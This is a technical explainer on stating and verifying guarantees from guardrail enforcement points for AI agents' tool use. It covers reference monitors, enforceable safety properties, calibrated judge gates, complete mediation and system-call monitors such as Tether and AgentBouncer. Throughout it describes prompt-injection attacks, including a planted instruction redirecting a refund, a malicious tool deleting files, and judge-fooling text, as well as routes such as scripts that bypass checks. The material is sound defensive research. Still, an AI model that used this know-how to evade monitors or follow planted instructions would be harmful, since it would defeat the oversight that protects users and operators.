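# Stating and verifying what guardrail enforcement points guarantee for AI agents' tool use

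## Enforcement points and the guarantees claimed for them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change a file, send an e-mail or pay out money. The model produces a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and other software runs the function. A *guardrail* is a check that can allow, block, change or hold the proposed action. An *enforcement point* is the place in the execution path where the result of that check takes effect. Developers make strong claims for enforcement points, for instance that an agent "cannot" leak a file or that a guardrail is "provably secure". Whether these claims hold depends on conditions that were established in computer security by 1972 and that many 2026 preprints apply to agents. In most cases, the people who built the systems in these preprints also tested them.

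Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds through a tool, `refund(order, amount, account)`. Under the shop's rules, a customer may receive at most 100 euros a day, and money may go only to the card on file. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a retail agent reads an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output and bills a price difference to the attacker's gift card. With the paper's monitor in place, the call fails because the customer has not confirmed it and the gift card does not belong to her account.

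### From the model's proposal to the effect

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 40 euros back. She has already received 30 euros that day for another order. Her message goes to the *harness*, the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) states that a harness needs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, some way to manage what the model reads, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The harness describes each tool to the model as a typed schema. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets software parse the model's tool requests instead of inferring them from free text.

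The model responds with a call to `refund` with the order number, the amount 40 and the customer's card. The harness parses this text and, just before running the tool, reaches a *hook*, a fixed event at which it calls outside code. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) takes the term from Linux Security Modules, a framework for attaching access checks to the Linux kernel, and advises developers to define policies separately from the hooks that enforce them.

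The code behind the hook needs facts to decide on a call. LEANGUARD, which checks calls against rules written in the proof language Lean 4, treats the proposed call as untrusted data and takes its facts from a snapshot of the shop's backend. The model therefore cannot satisfy a rule by generating a claim that the customer has agreed. In the kettle case, the check looks up the order and customer, adds 40 euros to the 30 already paid to her, and compares the account with her record. The sum is 70 and the card matches, so the check returns the *verdict* "allow". If she had already received 70 euros, the sum would have been 110 and the verdict "deny".

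Many systems add a third answer to "allow" and "deny". *Agentao* (2026), a harness that developers can embed in other programs, has a permission function that takes the tool, its arguments, the state of the run and the active policy. The function returns "allow", "deny" or "prompt", where "prompt" means that a person must confirm.

A verdict takes effect only if some component holds the tool call until the verdict arrives and then acts on it. In SP 800-207, a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a policy engine makes the decision and a policy enforcement point, placed between a user and a resource, applies it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves the enforcement point to the tool call, so that a system can stop an agent from moving funds even when the agent is allowed to read the account. Deciding and enforcing can fail independently.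 If the engine adds up the wrong refunds, even a perfectly placed enforcement point will let 110 euros be paid out, which is over the limit. The limit also fails if the engine adds correctly but a second program can send money without asking it.

After an "allow", the tool sends a request to the payment provider. Once the provider accepts, the call has had an *effect*, a change outside the agent. The *commit point* is the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw the effect by itself. The shop's provider offers no cancellation, so the commit point here is when it accepts the request. A clerk could later ask the customer to return the money, but that would be a new transaction. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) counts an outgoing event as an effect if its release makes it observable from outside, and as irreversible from that moment.

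What a call requests and what it does can also differ. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes Req(*a*) for the protected effects that an action *a* requests, as the monitor has verified them, and Eff(*S*, *a*) for the effects that *a* produces when it runs in state *S*. A check on the request protects anyone only if

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*),

that is, if the action never does more than the monitor took it to request. Suppose a programmer updates the refund tool so that it also returns the 5 euros of postage. The call still reads 40, and 45 euros leave the shop.

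### The reference monitor

The classical account of a trustworthy check comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which a panel of experts prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. The panel concluded that existing systems could protect against accidents but not against a malicious user with legitimate access. It proposed the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every reference by a program to data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

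- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can alter.
- It must always be invoked. If a designer suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Without that, nobody can know that it works in all cases. In Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, this amounts to saying that someone must be able to prove it correct.

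Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not qualify as the mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

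The *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. Which components it includes depends on the design. KAIROS runs the agent inside a virtual machine and monitors the machine's boundary, and Hempel and colleagues count the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer as trusted. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) attach their monitor, FORGE, inside the agent's software framework. They therefore have to trust the monitor, the code that intercepts actions there and the code that records how events depend on one another, but like Hempel and colleagues, they do not trust the model.

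Some recent papers explicitly claim that their systems meet Anderson's requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor, ARM, that runs in a separate process as the only proxy between the model's client and the tool server, and passes each call through four layers with fixed, deterministic rules. The software provides the separate process and the fixed rules, but whether every call passes through the proxy depends on the installation, and the paper claims this only for a deployment with no other path to the tools. Anderson's concept was conditional too, since it assumed that the system had identified its users correctly, that someone guarded the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware worked.

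### What a guarantee has to state

Saying "We have a guardrail" settles none of these matters. The speaker may mean a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software vendor Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that a system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. He has a commercial interest, but the path of the refund call supports his point, since a prompt influences only what the model proposes. The guardrail may also exist but not run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) starts from a developer who advertises a public guardrail and then skips it or runs an altered version, while the user sees only the finished answer.

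Terms such as "provably secure" and "certified" need the same scrutiny. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves, step by step along a run, that no sequence of proposals from a hostile model can lead to an unsafe state. The proof assumes that the monitor mediates every action and that the formal description of each action is correct, which are the two things an engineer would most want to check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) is more careful and uses "certified" only for enforcement that takes certain judgements as given (such as whether an e-mail contains personal data) or for a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions.

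A usable *guarantee statement* has four parts: a property, the assumptions it rests on, the effects it covers and the evidence for it.

A guarantee has to be stated exactly enough for an outsider to recognise a violation. LEANGUARD's guarantee is that no call executes if the Lean policy denies it. The policy allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable prohibition matches and every rule evaluates without error. Sankar and colleagues tested this with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Without the monitor, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids; with it, they executed none. A language model acting as judge still found a breach of the benchmark's written policy in 5.6% of the guarded episodes, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate.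 Some breaches are expected even when no call violates the Lean policy, because its rules cover only the part of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

Applying FORGE's mathematical result to a running system requires assumptions. Palumbo and colleagues name two: the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives describe the events faithfully. They also state that FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the policy permits it.

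The third part of a guarantee is the set of effects it covers. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) model the network requests, file operations and process launches of agents that hunt for vulnerabilities in a client's web systems. For these effects, they can prove that the agent stays within the scope the client has authorised. Harmful content inside a permitted request gets only best-effort screening, which they class as mitigation. They do not address information hidden in the timing of requests.

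A proof and a test are evidence for different parts of a statement. David and colleagues checked their core theorems in Lean, and they note that this validates the derivation but not the deployment, because Lean cannot check whether an engineer has placed every hook. Attack tests do examine the deployment, but a failed attack proves little. Anderson wrote that when the "tiger teams" of his day tried and failed to break into a system, its security remained unknown.

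### Effects and behaviour

All of these statements concern what happens outside the agent. A developer might instead make a claim about the model, such as that it ignores planted instructions in 97 cases out of 100. That rate is measured on a sample of inputs, but an attacker who can choose the inputs has no reason to stay within the sample, and the next version of the model may score differently. The theorem of David and colleagues assumes nothing about the model's behavior. It holds even for an agent that follows an attacker's instructions or only pretends to be well behaved, because the monitor checks the network request regardless of the agent's reason for making it.

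Hempel and colleagues make both kinds of claim about KAIROS. They guarantee that every effect leaving the isolated environment passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes observable outside. This guarantee, which they call confinement, holds even for a fully hostile agent, as long as the trusted components work and no unmonitored channel exists. They count the link to the model's provider as internal and assume that the provider does not help the attacker. They do not guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects, which they call authorization, so an attack can still succeed despite confinement. Authorization depends partly on a language model or a person who rules on doubtful cases. They measured it instead on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, where the share of successful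 attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7%.

Guarantees about effects also have a weakness, because an agent can satisfy them by achieving nothing. For example, a refund tool that refuses everyone would obey both of the shop's rules. On DTap, a second benchmark of attacks, Sankar and colleagues gave their agents permission to read but not to write. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

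### The refund guarantee, vague and precise

The shop might first write, "Our AI agent has guardrails that prevent unauthorised refunds." This statement does not define "unauthorised" or make clear whether "prevent" refers to an instruction in a prompt or to a service that holds the payment key. A precise version includes all four parts.

| Part | Statement for the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Property | For each customer and each calendar day on the payment ledger's clock, the refunds that the agent starts and the provider accepts total at most 100 euros. Each one goes to the card on file at the moment of acceptance. |
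| Assumptions | Only the refund service holds the provider's key. The service checks a refund and sets its amount aside in one step, and nothing alters the request afterwards. The order number belongs to the customer who has logged in. The ledger and the customer records are correct and current. A refund with an unknown outcome counts towards the limit. The agent cannot change the card on file. |
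| Effects covered | Card refunds that the agent starts. Vouchers, replacement goods, refunds by staff and promises in the agent's messages are excluded. |
| Evidence | A proof that the decision function never allows a sum above 100 euros, an inspection of which programs can use the key, and a test that sends many refunds for one customer at the same time. |

The trusted computing base consists of the refund service, the ledger with its clock, the customer records, the login system, the key store and the provider's interface. It does not include the model. The precise guarantee also covers less than the vague one seemed to. A customer who lies about a broken kettle will get her 40 euros, because neither rule requires that a refund be deserved.

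Most of the assumptions are instances of general properties. Complete mediation means that every route to a refund passes through the check. Atomicity means that the provider receives the refund the service approved, with no relevant change in between. Provenance is the recorded origin of the order number, the amount and the account. Completeness of context means that the check receives every fact the right verdict depends on, such as the 30 euros from the morning. An indeterminate result is a check that ends without a usable verdict, or a refund whose outcome is unknown.

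## Which policies an enforcement point can enforce

Even if all the assumptions behind the shop's refund guarantee hold, the refund service can enforce only some policies. It can enforce the limit of 100 euros a day because every breach happens at a particular payment, which the service can refuse. A promise that every customer with a valid claim will eventually get her money is not enforceable this way, because refusing calls does not cause a refund to be paid. There is also no point at which the promise has definitely been broken, since the refund may still come later.

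### Safety properties

A policy like the refund limit is a *safety property*, a technical term that does not imply that the policy prevents harm. A run is a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and *P* is the set of runs that the policy permits. *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* begins with a finite sequence of actions, called a *bad prefix*, that no run in *P* begins with. Refunds of 30, 40 and 40 euros to one customer on one day form a bad prefix, because the shop has paid out 110 euros whatever happens next.

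*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so whether a run is allowed can't depend on other runs. It can't see future steps, so it must stop a run that currently breaks the policy even if a later step would have fixed the violation. It must also stop a forbidden run after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

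A monitor cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly. Whether a program leaks a secret through some output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor never observes that other run. A developer can substitute a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless messages.

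Not every safety property is enforceable. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, since a wait of eleven seconds is a bad prefix, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider points out that if the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

### Monitors that hold actions back

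A monitor that can do more than stop the program can enforce more policies. *Edit automata*, for example, can suppress an action and insert it later. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) described monitors with these powers, and Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed them for programs that may run forever in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They require a monitor to be *sound* (its output always obeys the policy) and *transparent* (it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the policy).

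Suppose a rule requires any run that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property, because a run that has not yet performed an audit can still comply by performing one later. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding back the program's actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded. It releases the actions when the program performs the audit, and if the audit never happens, none of them take effect. Similarly, a database can make a transaction's changes visible only once the transaction is complete.

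Ligatti and colleagues proved that the method works for every *renewal property* that a computer can check and that permits the empty run. In a renewal property, an infinite run is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some others. The rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens is not a renewal property if there are two or more resources, since a program could close each one in turn while always keeping another open.

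A monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue without the real result. Ligatti and colleagues give the counterexample of e-mail, where a monitor cannot simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, and then decide to block the message. Tool calls often pose the same problem because an agent uses the tool's result to plan its next step. Unless the system can stage effects and release them later, an agent's monitor must decide on each call as it arrives.

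### The gate before an irreversible effect

In *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026), Shawn Ray determines which policies are enforceable under that restriction. He defines a *gate* as a function that takes the history of effects so far, the proposed action and the answers to certain questions of fact. It must return "allow", "block" or a substitute action before the commit point. The gate is sound if the effects it lets through obey the policy for every possible stream of proposals, including one from a hostile model. It is transparent if it never blocks, changes or delays an action in a stream that complies from start to finish.

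Ray's Theorem 1 states that a gate can enforce a policy in both senses if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine from the history whether a sequence of actions is still free of bad prefixes. The policy must permit at least one run. Ray proves this for gates with a fixed number of states, a fixed number of data registers, and a counter for each key, such as each customer. A remark extends the result to any gate that a computer can run.

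To prove one direction, we construct a gate that tracks the policy's current state and refuses exactly the actions that would complete a bad prefix. For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run *x* whose every finite beginning also begins some permitted run. If an agent proposes the actions of *x* one by one, then at each step the gate has received nothing that distinguishes *x* from some permitted run, so transparency forces it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, which contradicts soundness.

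The argument works only if soundness means that the resulting run is itself permitted. Ray's formal definition only rules out bad prefixes. Under that definition the theorem would fail, because a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing a policy that has no bad prefixes. The proof is plainly meant to use the stronger meaning, and the definition is easy to fix.

Ray illustrates the boundary with the policy that every `pay` must eventually be followed by a `confirm`. If the gate allows a proposed `pay`, the confirmation may never come and the money is gone. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. Allowing the gate to substitute actions or randomize its decisions does not help. The shop can avoid the problem by changing the policy to require confirmation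 before payment, which is a safety property.

### Checking the policy itself

A developer who has written a set of rules may want to know whether they can ever block anything, since a rule that never fires probably contains a mistake. Ray shows that no program can answer this for every set of rules once the rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so a developer could write a policy that fires exactly when a given program halts, and no general method can determine whether every program halts. The gate can still enforce such a policy call by call.

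The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, the rules compare counters only with fixed numbers, and each customer's counters are independent of everyone else's. A counter that has passed its limit never drops back below it, so the analysis can treat all values above the limit as the same. Because customers do not affect one another, the analysis only has to follow one of them. The memory required grows polynomially with the size of the policy, although the running time may grow exponentially.

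The refund limit meets these restrictions because it needs only one counter per customer per day and a single comparison with 100. If the shop later lets a returned refund lower the counter, the policy falls outside the class for which Ray proved the result.

### Rules that depend on a fallible judge

So far we have assumed that the gate has the correct facts. A database can supply facts about amounts and account numbers. But the assistant in Ray's running example, which handles e-mail and payments, also has a rule against sending personal data to unapproved recipients, and no simple program recognises personal data reliably. In practice, a language model or another classifier acts as judge and gives each proposal a risk score. The gate blocks any proposal whose score reaches a threshold.

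Such a gate makes two kinds of error. A *miss* lets a violation through, and a *false block* stops a compliant action. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. For a single decision, Ray writes roc_*I*(β) for the lowest rate of false blocks that any rule can achieve with information *I* and a miss rate of at most β. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule ranks proposals by how much more likely the information is under a violation than under compliance.

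No other rule that uses the same information can do better, however many models the developer combines. If two e-mails look identical to the judge and only one is a violation, the judge needs more information to tell them apart. Ray built 123 pairs from AgentDojo in which the tool call and the instruction text were the same, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that saw only the action would rank the pairs correctly half the time. Adding the context helps only if the judge can interpret it. With the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked 96.7% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, while a model with 3 billion ranked 56.1% correctly and one with 0.5 billion stayed at 50%.

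### How many violations a 1% bound needs

*Conformal calibration* is a way to choose a threshold that limits misses without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The developer collects *n* known violations and has the judge score them. Let *H* be the maximum number of steps in an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, and let δ be the acceptable probability that an episode contains a missed violation. The threshold is then the *k*-th lowest score, where

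*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1) δ / *H*⌋.

If *k* is 0, the gate blocks everything, which satisfies the bound trivially.

Suppose the shop's agent sends e-mails and the shop will accept a miss rate of 1% on a single e-mail that contains personal data. With *H* = 1 and δ = 0.01, *k* reaches 1 only when *n* is at least 99. With fewer violations, the gate would have to block every e-mail. With 99, the threshold is the lowest score that any of them received, and a new violation gets through only if it scores lower still. If the new violation comes from the same source as the others, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new one gets through is at most 1 in 100.

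The 1% is an average over all the samples the shop might have collected. If the violations are independent and no scores tie, the true miss rate will exceed 1% for about 37% of those samples (0.99⁹⁹), and the shop will not know whether its own sample is one of them.

A bound of 1% per e-mail is also weak over a long episode. The *union bound* adds up the probabilities of a miss at each step, so over 50 e-mails it allows a miss in up to 50% of episodes. If all 50 were violations and the misses were independent, the figure would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If only one e-mail in a hundred is a violation, the bound for the episode drops to 0.5%, but an attacker can raise that share. To guarantee 1% for the whole episode in every case, the shop needs a bound of 0.02% per e-mail, which requires at least 4,999 labelled violations.

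Ray proves that a developer can avoid the factor of 50 by calibrating on whole episodes. By the same arithmetic, 99 recorded episodes could be enough, but this requires future episodes as a whole to resemble the recorded ones.

All of these bounds assume *exchangeability*, which means that past and future violations could be shuffled together without anyone being able to tell. An attacker who rewrites the text that the judge reads breaks this assumption. If the rewriting can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the bound for the episode becomes δ + *H*η. With 50 steps and an η of 0.02, the bound is more than 1 and guarantees nothing. The attacker's wording doesn't affect the refund limit's check, which adds up amounts in a ledger. The limit therefore holds for every sequence of proposals, while the calibrated gate's guarantee holds on average for proposals like those in the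 sample.

### What 23 judges achieved

Ray tested 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and a dedicated guardrail model, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, which he counted as violations. The probability that a judge gave a random violation a higher score than a random user task ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%. Larger models did not consistently do better. Ray gave the judges only the instruction, without the tool call or anything that preceded it, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless out of context.

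For a target of missing at most 5% of violations, all 23 judges got a threshold that blocked everything, because Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 violations, and the formula requires 19. For a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the violations and wrongly blocked 78.0% of the user tasks. For a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data do not show that it met the target. Of the 92 results across four targets and 23 judges, the gate blocked everything in 24, the upper limit was within the target in 26, and only the observed rate was within the target in 42.

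Ray tested rewriting by adding one fixed text of 16 tokens to what the judge read, leaving the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges he tested this way, and he found no clear effect on the other three. The text was not tailored to any judge, so an attacker who tailored it might raise the miss rate further.

### When blocking changes the next proposal

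Ray proves that even unlimited logs from an agent running without a gate can be insufficient to estimate how well a gate would perform. Suppose two agents behave identically as long as nothing stops them. After a block, one finishes safely, while the other may propose a new violation. Their logs without a gate are the same, but to prevent every violation, the gate has to keep blocking the second agent, including some of its compliant actions. A developer therefore can't tell from the logs how many compliant actions a gate would have to block to prevent every violation.

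Ray therefore also ran an agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the gate in place. He used 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition and tried two judges at different thresholds.

| | No gate | 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 | 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

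The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most tool calls. It also cut the share of completed office tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack succeeded in those tasks even without a gate. The milder gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared them one by one. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the milder gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. He takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking steered the agent into them. Some of them may be due to chance, because two runs without any gate on the same episodes produced different numbers of successful attacks, 45 and 38.

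### How much of a policy deterministic checks can cover

Since deterministic checks give much stronger guarantees than judges, it matters how many real requirements they can cover. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) looked for requirements in 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. Of these, 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements, and 24% only set goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven of the 80 stated rules that someone could verify.

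From these they chose τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which simulates an in-car voice assistant. They treated every sentence of the written policies as a candidate requirement. They also added MedAgentBench, which covers work with medical records. MedAgentBench had no suitable policy, so they had language models generate one, partly through an automated hazard analysis.

Hong and colleagues sorted the requirements by hand. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that no behaviour of the agent could fulfil. They counted a requirement as enforceable if at least one of six mechanisms could enforce it:

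- a check on a tool's arguments against stored data, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer;
- a fixed format for calls;
- a rule about the order of calls;
- tracking of where information flows;
- a confirmation that code requests from the user;
- a prewritten response.

By this standard, 93 of 126 requirements (74%) were enforceable: 42 of 51 in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench. Only five of the 93 needed rules about order or information flow, and all five came from the medical policy.

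The 74% figure depends heavily on the choice of policies, and would be 86% without the machine-written medical policy. The labels for ten of the 34 medical requirements are only judgements, because the team lacked the expertise to write the checks, such as those for the right dosage units for each drug. However, a larger set of mechanisms might cover more, and Hong and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound.

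The remaining 33 requirements mostly concern what the agent says or how someone would interpret a conversation. Some prescribe a tone, such as neutrality. Others forbid the agent to make up information, or require it to ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Others require common sense, such as the rule that an airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. In Ray's terms this rule is a safety property, since a premature offer is a bad prefix, but no simple program can tell whether a customer has explicitly asked. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but the rule would also block compensation for customers who ask in other words.

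Hong and colleagues also ran agents with and without the checks. With the rules only in the prompt, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable requirement in 52% of the τ²-bench tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. With the checks, the rate was necessarily zero because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. The share of completed tasks did not fall. For GPT-5 it rose from 59% to 72% on CAR-bench, while the increases on τ²-bench were too small to be statistically significant. The researchers think the error messages helped because the agent could see which rule it had broken and try something else.

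## Whether every effect passes through the check

Ray's theorems and the rules that Hong and colleagues turned into code apply only to actions that reach the check. Suppose the shop gives its support agent a second tool, `run_script(code)`, for sorting spreadsheets of delivery dates. If scripts can read the payment provider's key, a script can also call the provider directly to return 40 euros to a card, and the check on `refund` never runs.

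*Complete mediation* means that every route to an effect passes through the enforcement point. Because the property concerns effects rather than tools, a developer can't establish it by attaching a check to each tool that looks dangerous.

### Effects instead of tool names

Two calls are *effect-equivalent* for a class of effects if they cause the same effects in that class. The script is equivalent to `refund` with the amount 40 for card refunds, but not for entries in the shop's ledger, because it leaves none. An unmediated route can therefore also undermine the check on the mediated one. If a script has paid a customer 80 euros without a ledger entry, the refund service will allow her another 100, even though its own logic is correct.

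A claim of coverage has to name a class of effects, such as "card refunds that the provider accepts". It also needs an argument that nothing the agent can start will cause such an effect without passing the check. The same installation may cover refunds but not messages to customers, which the agent could send through an e-mail tool, a script, or the comment field of a delivery service that notifies the recipient.

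### Places to intercept an action

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, claim that software can intercept an agent's action at exactly three points, which they call planes: a hook inside the agent's framework, a proxy on the protocol between the harness and the tool server, and a proxy on the network path to the model provider. The table adds the operating system, where a check can intercept *system calls*, a program's requests to the kernel to open a file, start a process or make a connection.

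| Place | What a check sees | What it can't see | Cost of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the framework | The parsed call, the agent that made it and the framework's state | What the tool's code does once it runs, and code that calls a service without the hook | The framework must offer a hook, and each framework needs its own adapter |
| Tool protocol | Every call and result on the protocol, as structured messages | Tools that don't use the protocol, and what the tool server does after receiving a call | A proxy in front of the tool servers, with no change to the framework |
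| Path to the model provider | Requests to the model and its responses | The tools' own traffic, and which of several agents in one process made a call | A proxy, plus code that reconstructs tool calls from the raw traffic |
| Operating system | Files, processes and connections, whichever program uses them | The purpose of an operation, the contents of encrypted requests and what a remote service does with them | An isolated environment, interception that slows programs down and a translation of low-level events into meaningful ones |

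Developers can combine these places. Bhardwaj and colleagues put their policy in a single function and translate its verdict into each framework's way of vetoing a call. In an earlier version, however, two adapters stored the same fact in different formats, so one rule worked during enforcement but silently evaluated to false during measurement.

Some frameworks don't let a check stop a tool call before it runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish *pre-action denial*, which prevents the tool from running, from *post-action denial*, which lets it run and withholds the result from the agent. Post-action denial is useless for a refund because the customer already has the money. Their library therefore includes a list of the frameworks and interfaces where real enforcement is impossible.

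When the agent runs the refund script, the framework hook receives the script's text. The tool-protocol proxy also receives it if the script tool uses the protocol, and the proxy on the path to the model provider can find it in the model's response. Predicting from this text what the script will do is unreliable for general code. None of the three receives the request to the payment provider, because the script sends it directly.

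*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example in which even the text is harmless. An attacker supplies a tool that checks whether a code patch is well formed, as its description promises, but also deletes a system file. The call and its result look like those of a legitimate tool, so a check on any of the three planes cannot detect the attack. AgentBouncer intercepts the system call and blocks the deletion, and the agent still finishes its task.

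The claim that there are exactly three planes is therefore wrong if it is about effects, but more plausible as a list of places to catch a proposal on its way from the model to the tool. Besides checking effects at the operating system, a developer can intercept the traffic that tools send, as *ShieldNet* (2026) does with a decrypting proxy and recorded network packets. Hempel and colleagues note that at KAIROS's virtual-machine boundary, a tool call and a script written by the agent reach the monitor as the same event. The service that carries out the effect can also check requests, as the shop's refund service does.

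A monitor in the right place must also act in time. Joos and Pradel ran the malicious patch tool against AgentSentinel, an existing defence that watches operating-system events and kills suspicious processes. AgentSentinel correctly flagged the deletion, but only after the file was gone.

System calls show what a program is doing but reveal little about why. AgentBouncer therefore uses a language model to judge whether an operation is necessary and safe, based on the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason. Fixed rules and stored decisions handle routine cases. In Joos and Pradel's tests with 340 attacks on programming agents, AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. Supervision added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

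### How Tether infers what a command does

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, also work from system calls but decide with fixed rules. Their system, built at Google and Google DeepMind, monitors agents that run commands on a Linux machine. Their example has an agent that may upload a status report to a website but must keep the company's inventory private:

1. The agent uploads the report.
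2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again.

The first and third commands are identical, but the third would leak the inventory. A rule based only on the command must give both the same result.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so changes don't reach the real files. Meanwhile, strace records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Isolate, a component of Tether, translates these records into eleven kinds of abstract action, including `read`, `write`, `copy`, `delete` and `uploadNet`, and a monitor checks the actions against the policy. If the monitor allows them all, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them. The proxy allows or blocks each network request based on the actions seen so far, so Tether can't recall a request it has already forwarded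 if a later step in the same command breaks the policy.

Isolate keeps a list of the files each process has read. When the process writes to a file, Isolate reports a `write` if the list is empty, a `copy` if it contains one file and a `concatenate` if it contains several. If the process sends data over the network, Isolate reports an upload of every file on the list. Text printed to the terminal counts as a `read` by the agent because it goes into the model's context. For each connection, Isolate reports both the numeric address and the domain name, so a false name can't hide the real destination.

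The monitor's state is a triple

*S* = ⟨*T*, *P*, σ⟩,

where *T* is the label of what the agent has read so far, *P* is its privilege level (ordinary user or administrator) and σ assigns a label to each file or network host. Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. Write *a* ⊔ *b* for the least label that is at least as restrictive as both *a* and *b*. The main updates are then:

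- `read(r)` changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*r*), since the agent now knows what is in *r*;
- `write(r)` changes σ(*r*) to σ(*r*) ⊔ *T*, since the agent may have written down something it knows;
- `copy(s, d)` gives *d* the label of *s*, joined with a label for the folder that contains *d*.

In the example, the copy changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive. The rule for uploads requires a Public label, so the monitor allows the first upload and refuses the second. If a program copies a file without showing its contents to the agent, *T* doesn't change and the agent can still upload other public files.

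The labels also remove the need to list equivalent sequences of calls. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services that examines a log of past events. If *m* kinds of action can copy a file, a set of rules that recognises every chain of up to *k* copies before an upload needs

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. With three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies, that is already 120, and a chain of five would match none of them. A single broader rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless files. Tether needs one rule because every copy passes its label on.

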